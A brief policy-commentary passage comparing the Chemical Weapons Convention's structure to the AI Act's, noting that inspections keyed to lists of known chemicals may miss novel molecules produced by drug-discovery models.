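The Chemical Weapons Convention has a structure much like the AI Act's. It forbids the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so its definition covers molecules nobody has invented yet. But its declarations and inspections rely heavily on lists of known chemicals. A new molecule from a drug-discovery model would be illegal as a weapon, but inspectors might have no reason to look for it.
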